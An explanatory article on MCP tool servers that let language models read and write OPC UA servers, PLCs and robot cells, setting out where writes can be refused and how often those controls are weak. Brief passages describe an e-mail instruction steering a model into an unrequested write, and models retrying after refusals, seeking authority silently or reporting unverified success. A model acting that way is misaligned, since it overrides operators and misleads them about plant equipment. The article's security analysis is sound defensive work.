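# Tool-calling interfaces that let language models read and write OPC UA servers, historians and industrial controllers

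## How a model's tool call reaches a controller, and where it can be refused

Tool-calling interfaces for industrial control are programs that let a large language model read from the computers that run a factory or waterworks, and in many cases write to them. A language model only produces text. In tool calling, an application shows the model a list of functions, the model outputs the name and arguments of one, and ordinary software runs that function and returns the result. Since 2025, developers, equipment vendors and standards bodies have published software that offers industrial functions in this form. Much of it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic popularized in November 2024. MCP has since become the de facto standard for connecting AI services, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

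Reading a tank level and changing a pump's speed are very different acts in a plant, even though they appear side by side in a list of tools. Whether a model can only read the level or also change the speed depends on downstream software and settings, and several people who may never have met control those settings.

### The plant side

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the industrial computer closest to the equipment, where it reads sensors and drives valves and motors. It runs its program in a continuous loop, and much of that program keeps quantities at target values, called setpoints. Operators mostly work through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which displays the plant's state and sends commands to the PLCs. Each measured or settable value in SCADA has a name, called a tag. A historian is a database of time-stamped measurements that engineers use to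 look up past values, such as last Tuesday's temperatures. Engineers write the PLC's program and load it into the PLC with an engineering tool such as Siemens TIA Portal. Access to this tool therefore gives more control than access to a setpoint, because it can change what the PLC does with every setpoint it receives.

OPC UA is a vendor-neutral standard that lets software read and write data and call functions on industrial equipment. An OPC UA server, which may run inside the PLC or on a computer beside it, presents the equipment as a tree of nodes. A node can be a measured value, a setpoint or a method, which is a function that a client can run. The OPC Foundation, an industry body, maintains the standard and has also published its own tool server.

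A tool server is the program that offers tools to the model. Although it is called a server, it connects to the plant as an ordinary OPC UA client and has to log in.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a waterworks types "set pump 3 to 40 Hz" into a chat application. A variable-frequency drive powers the pump's motor, so the frequency determines the pump's speed. The PLC stores the target frequency in a variable, and an OPC UA server exposes that variable as a node.

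MCP calls the chat application the client. It runs the model, shows it the tools and may ask a person to approve calls. The client first sends the tool server a `tools/list` message. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. A tool server for this plant might list `browse_nodes`, `read_node` and `write_node`, the last with the description "Write a value to an OPC UA node" and two arguments, a node identifier and a value. The client puts all this into the model's input. The model cannot see a tool's code, so it relies on the name, description and schema.

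The model first outputs a call to `browse_nodes` to find the node that holds the setpoint of pump 3. It then outputs a call to `write_node` with that node's identifier and the value 40. The client application may prompt the engineer to approve the call. If the engineer approves, or if there is no prompt, the application sends a `tools/call` message, which the tool server translates into an OPC UA Write request. The OPC UA server checks the request and passes the value to the PLC. The PLC's program reads the new setpoint and the drive speeds up. The OPC UA server returns a status code, the tool server turns it into text, and the model outputs a message to the engineer that pump 3 is running at 40 Hz.

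That last message may go further than the evidence. OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write* specifies that a server should return a special success code for an unverified write when it has passed the value to an intermediate system and cannot verify that the device accepted it. If a tool server reduces every good code to "success", the model receives no indication that the write was unverified. Even a verified write confirms only the value in the controller, so someone has to read the measured speed to learn what the pump is doing.

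A failed tool call returns one of two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for example because it named an unknown tool. A tool execution error means the tool could not complete the request, for example because a value was out of range. The Model Context Protocol recommends passing execution errors to the model so it can correct the call and retry. Retrying is sensible for a flight search with a malformed date, but in a plant it means that a refusal often leads to a second attempt. A model that receives "maximum is 35 Hz" may well send 35, even though nobody requested that value.

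Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on 28 July that the new version of the protocol removes sessions, so each request is sent independently and carries its own client identity. Access to the plant depends on a separate login, which the tool server uses to connect to the OPC UA server. Unless the developer has built something more elaborate, that login is the same for every chat user.

### Labels on tools, and why they are only hints

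A tool definition can also carry annotations, which are optional labels for the tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026) reviewed them in a blog post in March, about a year after they entered the specification. Four of them are yes-or-no values:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, and not only additions | true |
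| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

By default, a tool without annotations is assumed to write and to be potentially destructive. These labels fit a plant fairly well. A setpoint write replaces the old value, so "destructive" is the safer label for it. Setting pump 3 to 40 Hz twice has the same effect as setting it once, but a tool that raises the speed by 5 Hz per call is not idempotent, and an automatic retry after a lost reply would do harm by raising the speed again.

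Client applications use the labels mainly to decide when to ask a person. A tool with `readOnlyHint: true` may run without a prompt, and one with `destructiveHint: true` may trigger a confirmation. But the server's developer writes the labels, and nothing in the protocol checks them against the code. Model Context Protocol's *Class McpServerToolAttribute* explains that in MCP's C# toolkit, a developer turns a function into a tool by placing an attribute above it, with `ReadOnly` as one of the settings. If a developer copies that line from `read_node` to `write_node` and forgets to edit it, the new tool writes to pumps but is labeled read-only. A malicious developer could do the same on purpose. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore warns that clients should never make tool use decisions based on annotations from untrusted servers.

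Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. The compromise was to make every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The March post reports that many servers ship without annotations, clients differ in how strictly they apply the pessimistic defaults, and most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. Model Context Protocol advises developers to rely on deterministic controls for actual safety guarantees.

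Annotations also describe one tool at a time, while people routinely connect several tool servers to the same model. Language models follow instructions in the material they read and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. If one tool server fetches e-mail and another writes to OPC UA nodes, an instruction in an e-mail could lead to a write that no engineer requested. Accurate annotations on both tools would not prevent this, although a client application could use them to require stricter approval once the model has read outside material.

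### What the OPC UA services can change

OPC UA groups its operations into services, and a tool server's tools are mostly wrappers around a handful of them.

| Service | What it does | Changes something? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns current values and other attributes of nodes | No |
| HistoryRead | Returns past values or events | No |
| Write | Sets values or other attributes of nodes | Yes |
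| Call | Runs a method on the server | Depends on the method |
| HistoryUpdate | Inserts, replaces or deletes past values or events | Yes, the record |
| AddNodes | Adds nodes to the server's tree | Yes, the tree |
| DeleteNodes | Removes nodes from the tree | Yes, the tree |

A single Write request can cover several nodes, but the standard doesn't define the order of the operations. Some may succeed while others fail, and the client is responsible for undoing a partly completed request. If a model opens a valve and starts a pump in one request, the pump may start first, or the valve may stay shut. A client that needs a fixed order has to send separate requests.

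Call is the hardest service to classify because the same service can run a method that fetches a diagnostic report or one that starts a production run. OPC Foundation's *5.12.2 Call* specifies that if the session ends while a method is running, the server discards the results, independently of the task it is performing. Closing the chat window therefore does not stop a method that has already begun.

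HistoryUpdate changes the pumps' recorded data without affecting how they run. OPC Foundation's *5.11.5 HistoryUpdate* defines separate refusals for a history that is not writable and for a user who may not update it. AddNodes and DeleteNodes change the structure that every other client sees. According to OPC Foundation's *5.8 NodeManagement Service Set*, nodes that a client adds remain after it disconnects, and deleting a node may also delete its child nodes, depending on the server. Clients that were monitoring a deleted node receive a notice that the node is unknown, so an operator's screen could lose a reading without any change in the equipment.

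In the OPC Foundation's profiles for version 1.04 of the OPC UA standard, the core server profile requires support for reading, but support for writing values is optional. If a server doesn't support writing, a model can't write values to it through OPC UA.

### What a node allows anyone, and what it allows this user

Each variable on an OPC UA server has an attribute called AccessLevel, a number in which each bit stands for one kind of access. OPC Foundation's *8.57 AccessLevelType* assigns the first four bits as follows: 1 for reading the current value, 2 for writing it, 4 for reading the history and 8 for writing the history. The access level is the sum of the numbers for the kinds of access the node permits. A level of 3 (1 + 2) lets clients read and write the current value but gives no access to the history. A level of 5 (1 + 4) lets them read both the current value and the history but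 write neither. The risk to the pump depends on whether the sum includes the 2, so 5 is safer than 3.

AccessLevel describes the node regardless of who is connecting. A second attribute, UserAccessLevel, has the same format but takes the user's rights into account. It can restrict what AccessLevel permits but not add to it. The setpoint of pump 3 might have an AccessLevel of 3 and, for a read-only account, a UserAccessLevel of 1.

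AccessLevel and UserAccessLevel do not always show whether a write is allowed. Under OPC Foundation's *5.6.2 Variable NodeClass*, a server that cannot obtain access information from the equipment behind it should report the variable as readable and writable, pass any write along and return the equipment's response. If it has no information about user rights, it should copy AccessLevel into UserAccessLevel. A value of 3 (readable and writable) in both attributes can therefore mean that everyone may write or that the server lacks access information. The standard also says that clients should not assume rights from UserAccessLevel, since the server may still return an error. The AccessLevel value originates with whoever configured the controller. OPC Foundation's *9.3.2 Access Level* makes PLC constants read-only and leaves the setting for all other variables to each vendor's programming system.

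This user's permissions depend on roles. When a client opens a session, the OPC UA server assigns the session one or more roles, and each node lists what each role may do there. OPC Foundation's *4.9 Roles* names three grounds for assigning a role: the user's identity, the client application's identity (which the client proves with a certificate), and the network address through which the client connects. The server combines the permissions of all the session's roles, so the client can write to a node if any one of those roles allows it.

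In a worked example in the standard, a user's permissions depend on the program he connects from. A user named Joe may write to a setpoint when he connects from the program OperatorStation1. When he uses the same login from a generic program, he receives only the role of an authenticated user and cannot even read the measurement. A tool server that logged in as Joe with its own certificate would have the same limited access as the generic program. If someone gave it a copy of the operator station's certificate and private key to get it working, it could write to the setpoint. The example also gives the user Root an administrator role, but only over the computer's internal address, 127.0.0.1. A tool server on the same machine as the OPC UA server can connect over that address, so if it held Root's login, it would also receive the administrator role under a rule meant for a person at the console.

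The standard suggests rights for a set of well-known roles. Observer can read live and historical data, Operator can also write some live data and call some methods, and Engineer can read and write configuration data and call methods. A model that should only advise people and change nothing would log in as Observer. But OPC Labs' *OPC UA Well-Known Roles* cautions that the suggested rights are imprecise and cannot serve as a normative reference, and OPC Foundation's *4.12 Roles* allows servers to implement all, some or none of the role mechanisms. The actual rights of an account called "observer" therefore depend on how the particular server is configured.

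OPC Foundation's *4.3 RoleSet* specifies that every session always has the Anonymous role, even when the client logs in with credentials. Any rights an administrator grants to Anonymous therefore apply to every client on the network, including tool servers, and changing a tool server's account cannot remove them.

OPC UA servers differ in how far they limit what an authenticated user can do. On Beckhoff's server for its own controllers, an administrator can set each authenticated user's rights down to single nodes, according to the company's *Access rights*. The server in version 3.18 of the SCADA product WinCC OA disables anonymous access by default. It then checks that the user exists and that the password is correct, but it does not verify the user's permissions, according to WinCC OA's *Authentication*. Requiring a password there would therefore not by itself limit what an identified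 user could do.

### Six places where a write can fail

Between the engineer's sentence and the pump, a request passes through six enforcement layers, each of which can stop it. They are listed here in the order the request reaches them.

| Enforcement layer | Who sets it | How it would stop "set pump 3 to 40 Hz" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool list | Developer or administrator of the tool server | `write_node` is missing, so the model has no such tool to choose |
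| 2. Approval prompt | Client application and its user | The engineer clicks "deny" |
| 3. Tool server's own checks | Developer or administrator of the tool server | The code returns an error, because of a read-only mode, a list of permitted nodes or a limit on values |
| 4. Session identity | Administrator of the OPC UA server | The account has no role that may write here: `Bad_UserAccessDenied` |
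| 5. Node permission | PLC programmer or OPC UA administrator | The node is not writable for anyone: `Bad_NotWritable` |
| 6. Controller | PLC programmer | The program caps the speed at 35 Hz, or ignores remote setpoints while the pump is under local control |

The write takes effect only if all six layers allow it, so adding a layer can only narrow what the model can do. A session has every permission that any of its roles grants, so an extra role can add permissions but never remove them. An administrator who gives the tool server's account an extra role to fix a reading problem may unknowingly let writes through layer 4.

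At layer 2, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends but does not require that a person be able to deny tool calls. Many developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction, so they often switch this layer off. At layer 3, MCP requires servers to validate all inputs and implement proper access controls. However, the NSA found that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often do not distinguish permission to read from permission to update.

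Range checks are weak in the middle of the path, at the OPC UA server. If the model mistakenly sends 400 instead of the engineer's 40, the value still has the right data type. The server must reject a value outside the valid range, but whether that range reflects this pump's limits depends on who built and configured the server. A limit in the tool server would catch the error, and the NSA recommends validating every tool call against expected ranges. A limit in the PLC program (layer 6) would also catch it, along with operators' typing errors, but it can act silently. The OPC UA server may report a successful write of 400, the PLC may cap the speed at 50, and the model may then report a speed that the pump never reached.

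### Hiding a tool, refusing a call and lacking the right

Vendors and developers use "read-only" for arrangements at different layers, and the differences decide how much the word is worth.

An administrator who wants the model at the waterworks only to read can most easily remove `write_node` from the tool list. The model then has no description of the tool and will normally not call it, but the function may still be in the program. MCP has an error for unknown tools, but the developer decides whether a hidden tool counts as unknown. If the tool server runs `write_node` for any message that names it, a different client application, or a model that has picked up the name from documentation, can still set the pump's speed. MCP now lets a server show each user the right tools by varying the list with the caller's authorization, but this restricts users only if the server applies the same check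 to the call.

Refusing the call in the tool server is more reliable, because the server's code checks the setting at the moment of the write, whatever the list contained. However, the check covers only the tools that the developer classed as writing, so a general `call_method` tool that remains available in read-only mode could still start the pump. A later change to the program could also remove the protection, and the NSA observes that a tool server which users already trust can often gain new capabilities without fresh approval.

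If the account lacks write permission, the OPC UA server refuses the write with `Bad_UserAccessDenied`, whether the tool server is working correctly, faulty or hijacked. This is because the OPC UA server, which makes the decision, is a separate program with a different administrator. The protection applies to the account, not the model, so it doesn't cover a second tool that has another login or access to the engineering tool.

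A plant can find out which arrangement it has without reading the tool server's code. It can connect an ordinary OPC UA client using the tool server's account, certificate and network address, then try to write to a harmless test node that has the same permissions as the real setpoints. If the write succeeds, only the tool list, the approval prompt and the tool server's code can block a model's write before it reaches the PLC, which may still reject it.

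## The OPC Foundation's own tool server

The OPC Foundation, which maintains OPC UA, has published a tool server called `opcua-mcp`. By default, it offers a model almost everything the standard can do, including writing. According to the Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp*, it exposes the standard's service calls as MCP tools so that assistants such as Claude and GitHub Copilot can work with OPC UA servers. Programmers get it from NuGet, the public package directory for Microsoft's .NET platform.

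The Foundation released three previews of the tool server between 24 August and 2 September 2026, and an early NuGet count put their combined downloads at only 165. Since then, OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Robotics.Client*, the library behind the tool server's robot commands, has reached a new preview on 11 November, and version 2.0.2 of the main server library, OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Server*, no longer carries a preview label. The tool server and the robot library came out on the same days in August and September, so a plant that installs the tool server now may well get a version newer than the September preview and should check the defaults again.

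### Two MCP servers from the same organisation

The Foundation also runs a separate MCP server that searches the text of the OPC UA specifications. It is easy to confuse with `opcua-mcp` but carries none of that server's risk to equipment. OPC Foundation's *Specification Context for AI Applications* lists four tools: `search_terms` finds defined terms, `search_nodes` finds node definitions, `search_cu` finds conformance units (named pieces of the standard that matter for certification), and `search_text` searches within one specification. The tools return snippets and links. *Updates to Online Reference for Humans and AI*, the OPC Foundation's announcement of the service, explains that a client has to fetch the full text from the linked web page.

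The service has no connection to any plant. With only these four tools, a model could explain what an access level of 3 means, but it could not look up the access level of pump 3's setpoint or change the setpoint. Plant staff who put "the OPC Foundation's MCP server" on a list of approved software should therefore specify which server they mean.

Both servers are part of a wider effort to make OPC UA useful to AI agents. OPC Foundation (2026) announced on 20 April that it would convert more than 430 companion specifications into formats that AI systems can search and read. A companion specification defines how one kind of equipment, such as a robot or a packaging machine, should present its data. Holger Kenn, who leads the Foundation's AI working group, said AI agents must be at least as correct and reliable as existing engineering approaches, and that grounding them in OPC UA's standard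 meanings was a step towards this.

That announcement concerned documents, and the uses it listed included engineering assistance, semantic search and documentation support. The `opcua-mcp` previews that followed in August went well beyond that. A model connected to both servers can look up what a robot's nodes mean and then send the robot a command.

### What a model gets by default

Users can start `opcua-mcp` with a chosen profile, a named set of tools, by adding an option such as `--profile services`. The default profile is `full`.

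The Foundation names 43 tools for the OPC UA services in `full`, and robot and camera tools come on top of those. Most of the 43 read values, browse the tree of nodes or manage subscriptions, through which a client receives new values as they change. Nine can change something in the plant, its records or the server's structure:

| Tool | What it can change |
|---|---|
| `Write`, `WriteValue` | Setpoints and other values |
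| `Call`, `CallMethod` | Whatever the method changes |
| `HistoryUpdate` | Stored past values and events |
| `AddNodes`, `DeleteNodes` | The items in the server's tree |
| `AddReferences`, `DeleteReferences` | The links between those items |

An engineer at the waterworks might install the tool server just to ask why pump 3 stopped overnight. The default profile also gives the model a tool for changing the pump's speed and another for editing the overnight record. Whether either tool would work depends on the approval prompt, the account and the equipment.

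The server has two tools for writing and two for calling because the Foundation added simpler "convenience" versions of common operations. If a client application blocks `WriteValue` by name to limit the model, the model can still use `Write`, which has the same effect on a pump.

The model can also search for OPC UA servers with `FindServersOnNetwork`, get the ways to connect to one with `GetEndpoints`, and open a connection with `Connect`. Unless the network or the tool server's configuration prevents it, the model may reach servers that the engineer never had in mind. Restricting its account on the pump station's server doesn't protect a server in the next building that accepts anonymous writes.

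### No profile that promises only to read

The other profiles are smaller. The Foundation's package description divides all eight by subject and presents none as read-only, so it doesn't identify a safe choice for an administrator whose model should only advise.

| Profile | Subject | Can it change anything? |
|---|---|---|
| `full` (default) | All OPC UA services and the specialised tools | Yes |
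| `core`, `services`, `administration` | Smaller selections | No promise that they only read |
| `pubsub` | Data that equipment broadcasts to subscribers | Yes |
| `diagnostics` | Captured network traffic | Yes, if someone enables replay |
| `robotics` | Robot tasks | Yes |
| `vision` | Cameras and image recognition | No promise that it only reads |

The names `core` and `services` don't imply that either profile leaves out Write and Call, which are both among the standard's services. An administrator can check whether an installed version offers them by starting the server with the chosen profile and reading its reply to `tools/list`. An independent OPC UA wrapper in the tool directory Glama does have a read-only setting, which hides its write tool and refuses any call to it.

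The `pubsub` profile could mislead someone in the same way, because publish-subscribe communication sounds as if it only involves receiving data. A device sends out its values, and any interested program can receive them. OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp.PubSub* also includes tools that control the publishers and subscribers while they run, and tools that invoke actions. If a model stopped the publisher of a tank level, every program that relied on those messages would lose the reading.

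Elsewhere in the same project, the developers left some tools off by default because they judged them too risky. OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp.Diagnostics* contains a tool that decodes recorded OPC UA traffic and one that replays it against a live server. These tools reveal encryption keys and can resend old messages, so they are unavailable until someone enables them in the configuration or through an environment variable. The same setting controls the decoding tool in OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp.PubSub.Diagnostics*.

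`Write` has no such switch in the default profile. The difference is defensible, since a write goes through a normal login and the OPC UA server can refuse it, whereas leaked keys undermine the secure connection itself. But replaying yesterday's message and writing yesterday's value could both leave the pump at the wrong speed, and the developers already had a working opt-in mechanism they could have used for `Write`.

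New releases can also add tools to a profile. The package for the third preview lacked the vision tools, which the Foundation expected to add in a later preview. One of the Foundation's suggested start commands accepts any 2.0.0 preview (`2.0.0-preview.*`). A plant that uses this command with the default profile may give the model new tools without anyone there deciding to add them. Naming an exact version in the command avoids this.

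### Local process or HTTP

The tool server can exchange messages with the client application in two ways. By default, the client application starts `opcua-mcp` on the same computer, and the two programs exchange text through standard input and output. This mode opens no network port for MCP and has no separate login to the tool server, so access depends on who can start programs under the account used on that computer.

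The alternative is HTTP, which the Foundation intends for remote clients. The Foundation's example starts the tool server on port 5100 and offers the tools at the path `/mcp`. The instructions include no user name, token or client certificate for this connection, so until a test shows otherwise, an administrator should assume any program that can reach the port can call the tools. A firewall can restrict which computers reach the port, and a web proxy in front of the tool server can require a login.

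A password on the OPC UA server covers only the tool server's own login, so it does not solve this problem. If `opcua-mcp` already has a session with write access to pump 3, a stranger on the office network could use that access through an unprotected HTTP port without knowing the password. Running the tool server locally removes that route, though an instruction hidden in a document the model reads could still lead to a write.

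### When another application includes the tools

The Foundation also distributes the tools as libraries, so a software company can build them into its own product. For example, a maintenance assistant could offer OPC UA tools alongside its own tools for work orders and spare parts. In the Foundation's example, the programmer selects the profile in the source code with `WithOpcUaCoreTools(McpToolProfile.Services)`.

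This means the programmer chooses the profile instead of the plant. An engineer who runs `opcua-mcp` directly can change the profile by restarting it with a different option. A customer of the maintenance assistant can change it only if the company has built a setting for it, and may not know that profiles exist. The profile also doesn't cover the company's own tools, so narrowing it doesn't stop one of them from writing to a PLC by another route.

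The libraries make it easy to pass one profile value to several packages at once. A package with no tools for that profile adds none and raises no error. A company could include the robot package in its product, ship it with the profile set to `Services`, and see no robot tools in the list. If a programmer later changed the profile to `Full` to get a missing diagnostic function, robot commands could appear too. A buyer who wants an assistant that only advises should ask for the tool list of the version they will receive, and ask again when it is updated.

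### Commands for robots

The robot package works at a higher level than `Write`. It builds on Robot Intent, a draft OPC UA model in which a client asks for a task and leaves the details of the motion to the robot's software. According to the OPC Foundation, the commands include moves, grasping, picking and placing, tool changes and waiting. A client can also combine steps into a mission. The model and its identifiers are provisional because the working group has not finished them.

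Such a command can take minutes, so OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Robotics.Server* treats each one as a small program with its own state, which continues after the method call that submitted it has returned. The software that hosts the robot's OPC UA server decides whether to admit a command, where to queue it and whether to accept a cancellation. A separate component, the executor, does the physical work and reports progress.

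According to the OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp.Robotics*, when the robot's server refuses a request, the tool server passes the exact failure code and message to the model. It does not retry, reinterpret the decision or implicitly request authority (the right to command the robot at that moment).

If the robot's server rejects a pick because the client lacks authority, the Foundation's package requires the model to request authority through a separate call. That call can appear in the log, and the client application can ask a person to approve it. Another tool server might request authority and resubmit the pick in the background. The engineer would then see only one successful tool call and wouldn't know about the rejection.

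This restraint applies only to the tool server, not to the model. The package includes tools for requesting authority and for retrying, so a model that receives a refusal can call them. If the client application approves all calls automatically, the whole sequence would take seconds. In the `full` profile, the model also has the general `Write` and `Call` tools and does not have to use the robot-specific ones.

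### Leaving the refusal to the equipment's server

Letting the equipment's server decide makes sense because it has current information about the machine, and its decision covers every client, including an operator's screen, a script and a model. If the tool server kept its own copy of the rules, somebody would have to update it whenever the robot cell changed.

Franka's *OPC UA API documentation* describes a method, `OpenBrakes`, that opens the brakes on a Franka robot arm. The robot's own server can refuse the call if the client's control token is invalid, the user lacks authorization, or the robot has a safety error. A tool server could perhaps keep a list of authorized users, but it couldn't reliably detect a safety error that occurred half a second ago.

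The argument is weaker for an ordinary setpoint. The Foundation's tool server relies on the equipment's side to check commands. The Robot Intent server has an admission step for every command, but a typical `Write` to pump 3 goes through only the general checks on user rights, data type and perhaps range.

Protection also depends on somebody having configured the equipment's server, and some products leave little to configure. The documentation for version 14.0 of Common Vision Blox, a software toolkit for industrial cameras, warns that its OPC UA server requires no authorization and does not encrypt its communication. Developers can attach their own code to read and write operations, and that code could still reject a value. Without it, the tool server's choice of account makes no difference, because the OPC UA server does not require one. WinCC OA's server poses a similar problem when a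 model has a valid login, because by default it checks the password but not the user's permissions.

Even a well-configured robot server cannot check a command against what the engineer asked for. If the model confuses two bins and submits a pick from the wrong one, the server would accept the command if it is within the robot's reach, comes from an authorized account and violates no safety rule. A person who notices the wrong bin number in the approval prompt could still stop it.

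## Open-source OPC UA wrappers by independent developers

Independent developers have published several smaller tool servers for OPC UA, and their names are easy to mix up. The OPC Foundation and the developers known as kukapay and mwieczorkiewicz each have a project named `opcua-mcp`. Glama's directory also has two entries titled *OPC UA MCP Server*. One describes kukapay's program, which can write to a plant, and the other describes a different developer's program, which can only read. A plant that approves one of these programs should record its developer and version as well as its name.

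| Tool server | Tools | Writes values? | Calls methods? | Read-only setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kukapay | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| midhunxavier | 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| mwieczorkiewicz | 18 | Yes, by default | No | Yes |
| The reading server on Glama | 3 | No | No | Not needed |

### How kukapay's server writes a value

kukapay's program is a single Python file of about 8 kB. The copy of the code on Glama handles "set pump 3 to 40 Hz" as follows:

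1. When the program starts, it takes the OPC UA server's address from the environment variable `OPCUA_SERVER_URL`, or tries port 4840 on its own computer if nobody has set one. It opens one connection and keeps it until it shuts down.
2. The model calls `write_opcua_node` with a node identifier and a value, both as text.
3. The tool reads the node's current value. If that is a floating-point number, the tool converts the text "40" to a floating-point number. If it is an integer, the tool converts the text to an integer. Otherwise the value stays text.
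4. The tool looks up the node's exact data type, attaches it to the value and sends the write.
5. If no error occurs, the model receives "Successfully wrote 40 to node" and the identifier. Otherwise it receives the error message.

In step 3, Python does not convert the text "40.0" to an integer, so that value fails on an integer node. Python also treats true and false as a kind of integer, so an on/off node accepts "1" but not "true". On a floating-point node, the text "inf" becomes an infinite number, and the tool sends it. The tool has no minimum or maximum for any node, so it converts 400 as readily as 40.

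It also has no list of permitted nodes and no approval step, so only the client application, the OPC UA server or the PLC can refuse a request. Its tools have no annotations, so a client application that follows MCP's defaults treats even the reading tools as potentially destructive. If the application asks an engineer to approve every temperature reading, the engineer may soon turn off the approval prompts.

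The success message repeats the value the model sent. The tool doesn't read the node again after writing. It also throws away the old value, which it had in memory at step 3, so neither the model nor the engineer learns the previous setpoint.

### One connection for reading and writing

All five of kukapay's tools use the connection from step 1, so the OPC UA server treats reading a tank level and changing a pump's speed as actions by the same user. To give the reading and writing tools separate accounts, an administrator would have to change the code or run two copies of the program.

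If the whole program used a read-only account, the OPC UA server would refuse its writes. Setting this up is awkward because the program has no setting for a user name, password or certificate. The program uses the python-opcua library, whose *OPC-UA Client Class* indicates that a user name can come from the server address, so an administrator could put one there. Without one, the program connects anonymously.

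To sign and encrypt the connection, a program must call a function in the same library before it connects. kukapay's code never calls it, so an OPC UA server that requires encryption would reject the program. If the program works with nothing but an address, the plant's server accepts anonymous, unencrypted connections. If the write tool works too, anyone who can reach that server over the network can probably change the same setpoints without a language model.

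### From two tools to five

The first packaged version, 0.1.0, had only `read_opcua_node` and `write_opcua_node`, according to PyPI's *OPC UA MCP Server*, so a user had to know a node's identifier and give it to the model. kukapay later added tools for browsing and for reading and writing many nodes. Browsing adds risk because it lets a model start at the top of the server's tree and find a setpoint that nobody mentioned.

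The tool for writing many nodes, `write_multiple_opcua_nodes`, sends the writes one after another and stops at the first error, although its description specifies a single request and a status code for each write. If a model sends commands to open a valve, start pump 3 and start pump 4, and the second write fails, the valve is already open, pump 4 never gets its command, and the model receives only an error about pump 3. Sending the writes separately does keep them in order, which a single OPC UA request for several nodes would not guarantee.

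Such a failure is quite likely, because this tool converts every number to a double-precision floating-point value, whatever the node's type. A strict OPC UA server will reject that value for an integer or on/off node. Glama's *opcua-mcp* shows an apparently older version of the code, in which the single-write tool has a similar fault. kukapay seems to have fixed the single-write tool but not this one.

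The README on Glama wrongly describes the tool for writing many nodes as "Read the value of a specific OPC UA node", evidently copied from another entry. This would mislead someone who reviews the README before installation, but the model receives the description in the code, which correctly says that the tool writes.

The program also switched to an older library as it grew. The instructions for version 0.1.0 install `asyncua`, while the current ones install `opcua`, the package for python-opcua. In a notice in Ecosyste.ms' *python-opcua*, the maintainers call that library deprecated and ask users to switch to its successor, `asyncua`.

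### Method calls in midhunxavier's server

The developer midhunxavier offers a similar server in Python and TypeScript, according to MCP.so's *OPC UA MCP Server*. Pkg Stats' *OPC UA MCP NPX Server* reproduces the README of the TypeScript version. That version has counterparts to kukapay's five tools and adds two. `get_all_variables` returns nearly every variable on the server, with its current value and description, in one call. `call_opcua_method` runs a method with whatever arguments the model supplies.

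*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) explains that engineers in skill-based manufacturing divide a machine's functions into "skills" that other software can call, and that OPC UA methods are the standard way to call them. One call might run a whole drilling operation, so an administrator who has made every setpoint read-only for the tool server's account still has to check which methods the account is allowed to run.

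The README's example requests include "Begin the cleaning cycle for Tank B" and "Stop all motors in emergency mode". The second is a poor use of the program, since the stop would depend on a chat application, a model and a network connection all working. In another example, the model writes "true" to a node and the result reads "Main conveyor motor started successfully", although the write shows only that the OPC UA server accepted a value. The README also states that the program connects without security and that production use needs proper security policies and authentication.

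Midhun Xavier later co-wrote *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), which is more open about such gaps. It presents tool servers for ten industrial protocols, including one with seven tools for OPC UA. Some servers have a switch that disables writing, such as `MODBUS_WRITES_ENABLED` for Modbus, an older and simpler industrial protocol. The paper calls these switches "configuration controls, not authentication". Every call runs with the same rights, whoever requested it, and the software keeps no tamper-evident record of calls. The paper recommends permissions for each tool, a log of all writes and human approval for safety-critical writes.

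Xavier and colleagues tested three of the ten servers in 870 runs with 2,820 tool calls. All 480 runs under normal conditions succeeded. But the equipment was simulated and ran on the same computer, and fixed scripts replaced the language model, so the results concern the software's reliability and not a model's judgment. The tests left out OPC UA method calls because the simulated methods were too unstable. In one test, the Modbus server rejected the value 70,000 because it exceeds 65,535, the maximum for a 16-bit number. That check only covers whether the number fits, so it would not block a pump speed of 400 Hz.

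### What `MCP_READ_ONLY` covers

mwieczorkiewicz's server has a proper read-only mode, which is off by default. With `MCP_READ_ONLY=true`, it hides four of its 18 tools and returns an error if a client calls one of them by name, according to Glama's *OPC-UA MCP Server*:

| Blocked tool | What it would do |
|---|---|
| `opcua_write` | Change a node's value |
| `opcua_disconnect` | Close the connection to the OPC UA server |
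| `opcua_subscribe` | Start a stream of updates, which the program restores after a restart |
| `opcua_unsubscribe` | End such a stream |

The other 14 tools read values, browse, search and manage the connection. `opcua_connect` has to stay available because a locally started copy doesn't connect to the plant until the client calls it. The server has no tool for calling methods, so the mode has no method calls to block. It blocks new tools until the developer classifies them as read-only, so an update is less likely to add write access unnoticed than with the OPC Foundation's `full` profile.

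A second setting, `MCP_ALLOWED_TOOLS`, lists tools to allow in addition to the read-only ones. Its documented example restores the two subscription tools, which seems reasonable for a monitoring assistant. But the documentation doesn't rule out adding `opcua_write`. If someone does, the model can change pump 3's speed even though the configuration still contains `MCP_READ_ONLY=true`, so an auditor has to check both settings.

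The program ignores the list of allowed tools unless read-only mode is on, so an administrator who sets only `MCP_ALLOWED_TOOLS=opcua_read`, expecting to permit just that tool, leaves all 18 available. In read-only mode, a misspelled tool name in the list stops the program at startup. Environment variables override the configuration file, so whoever starts the program can undo a read-only setting in the file.

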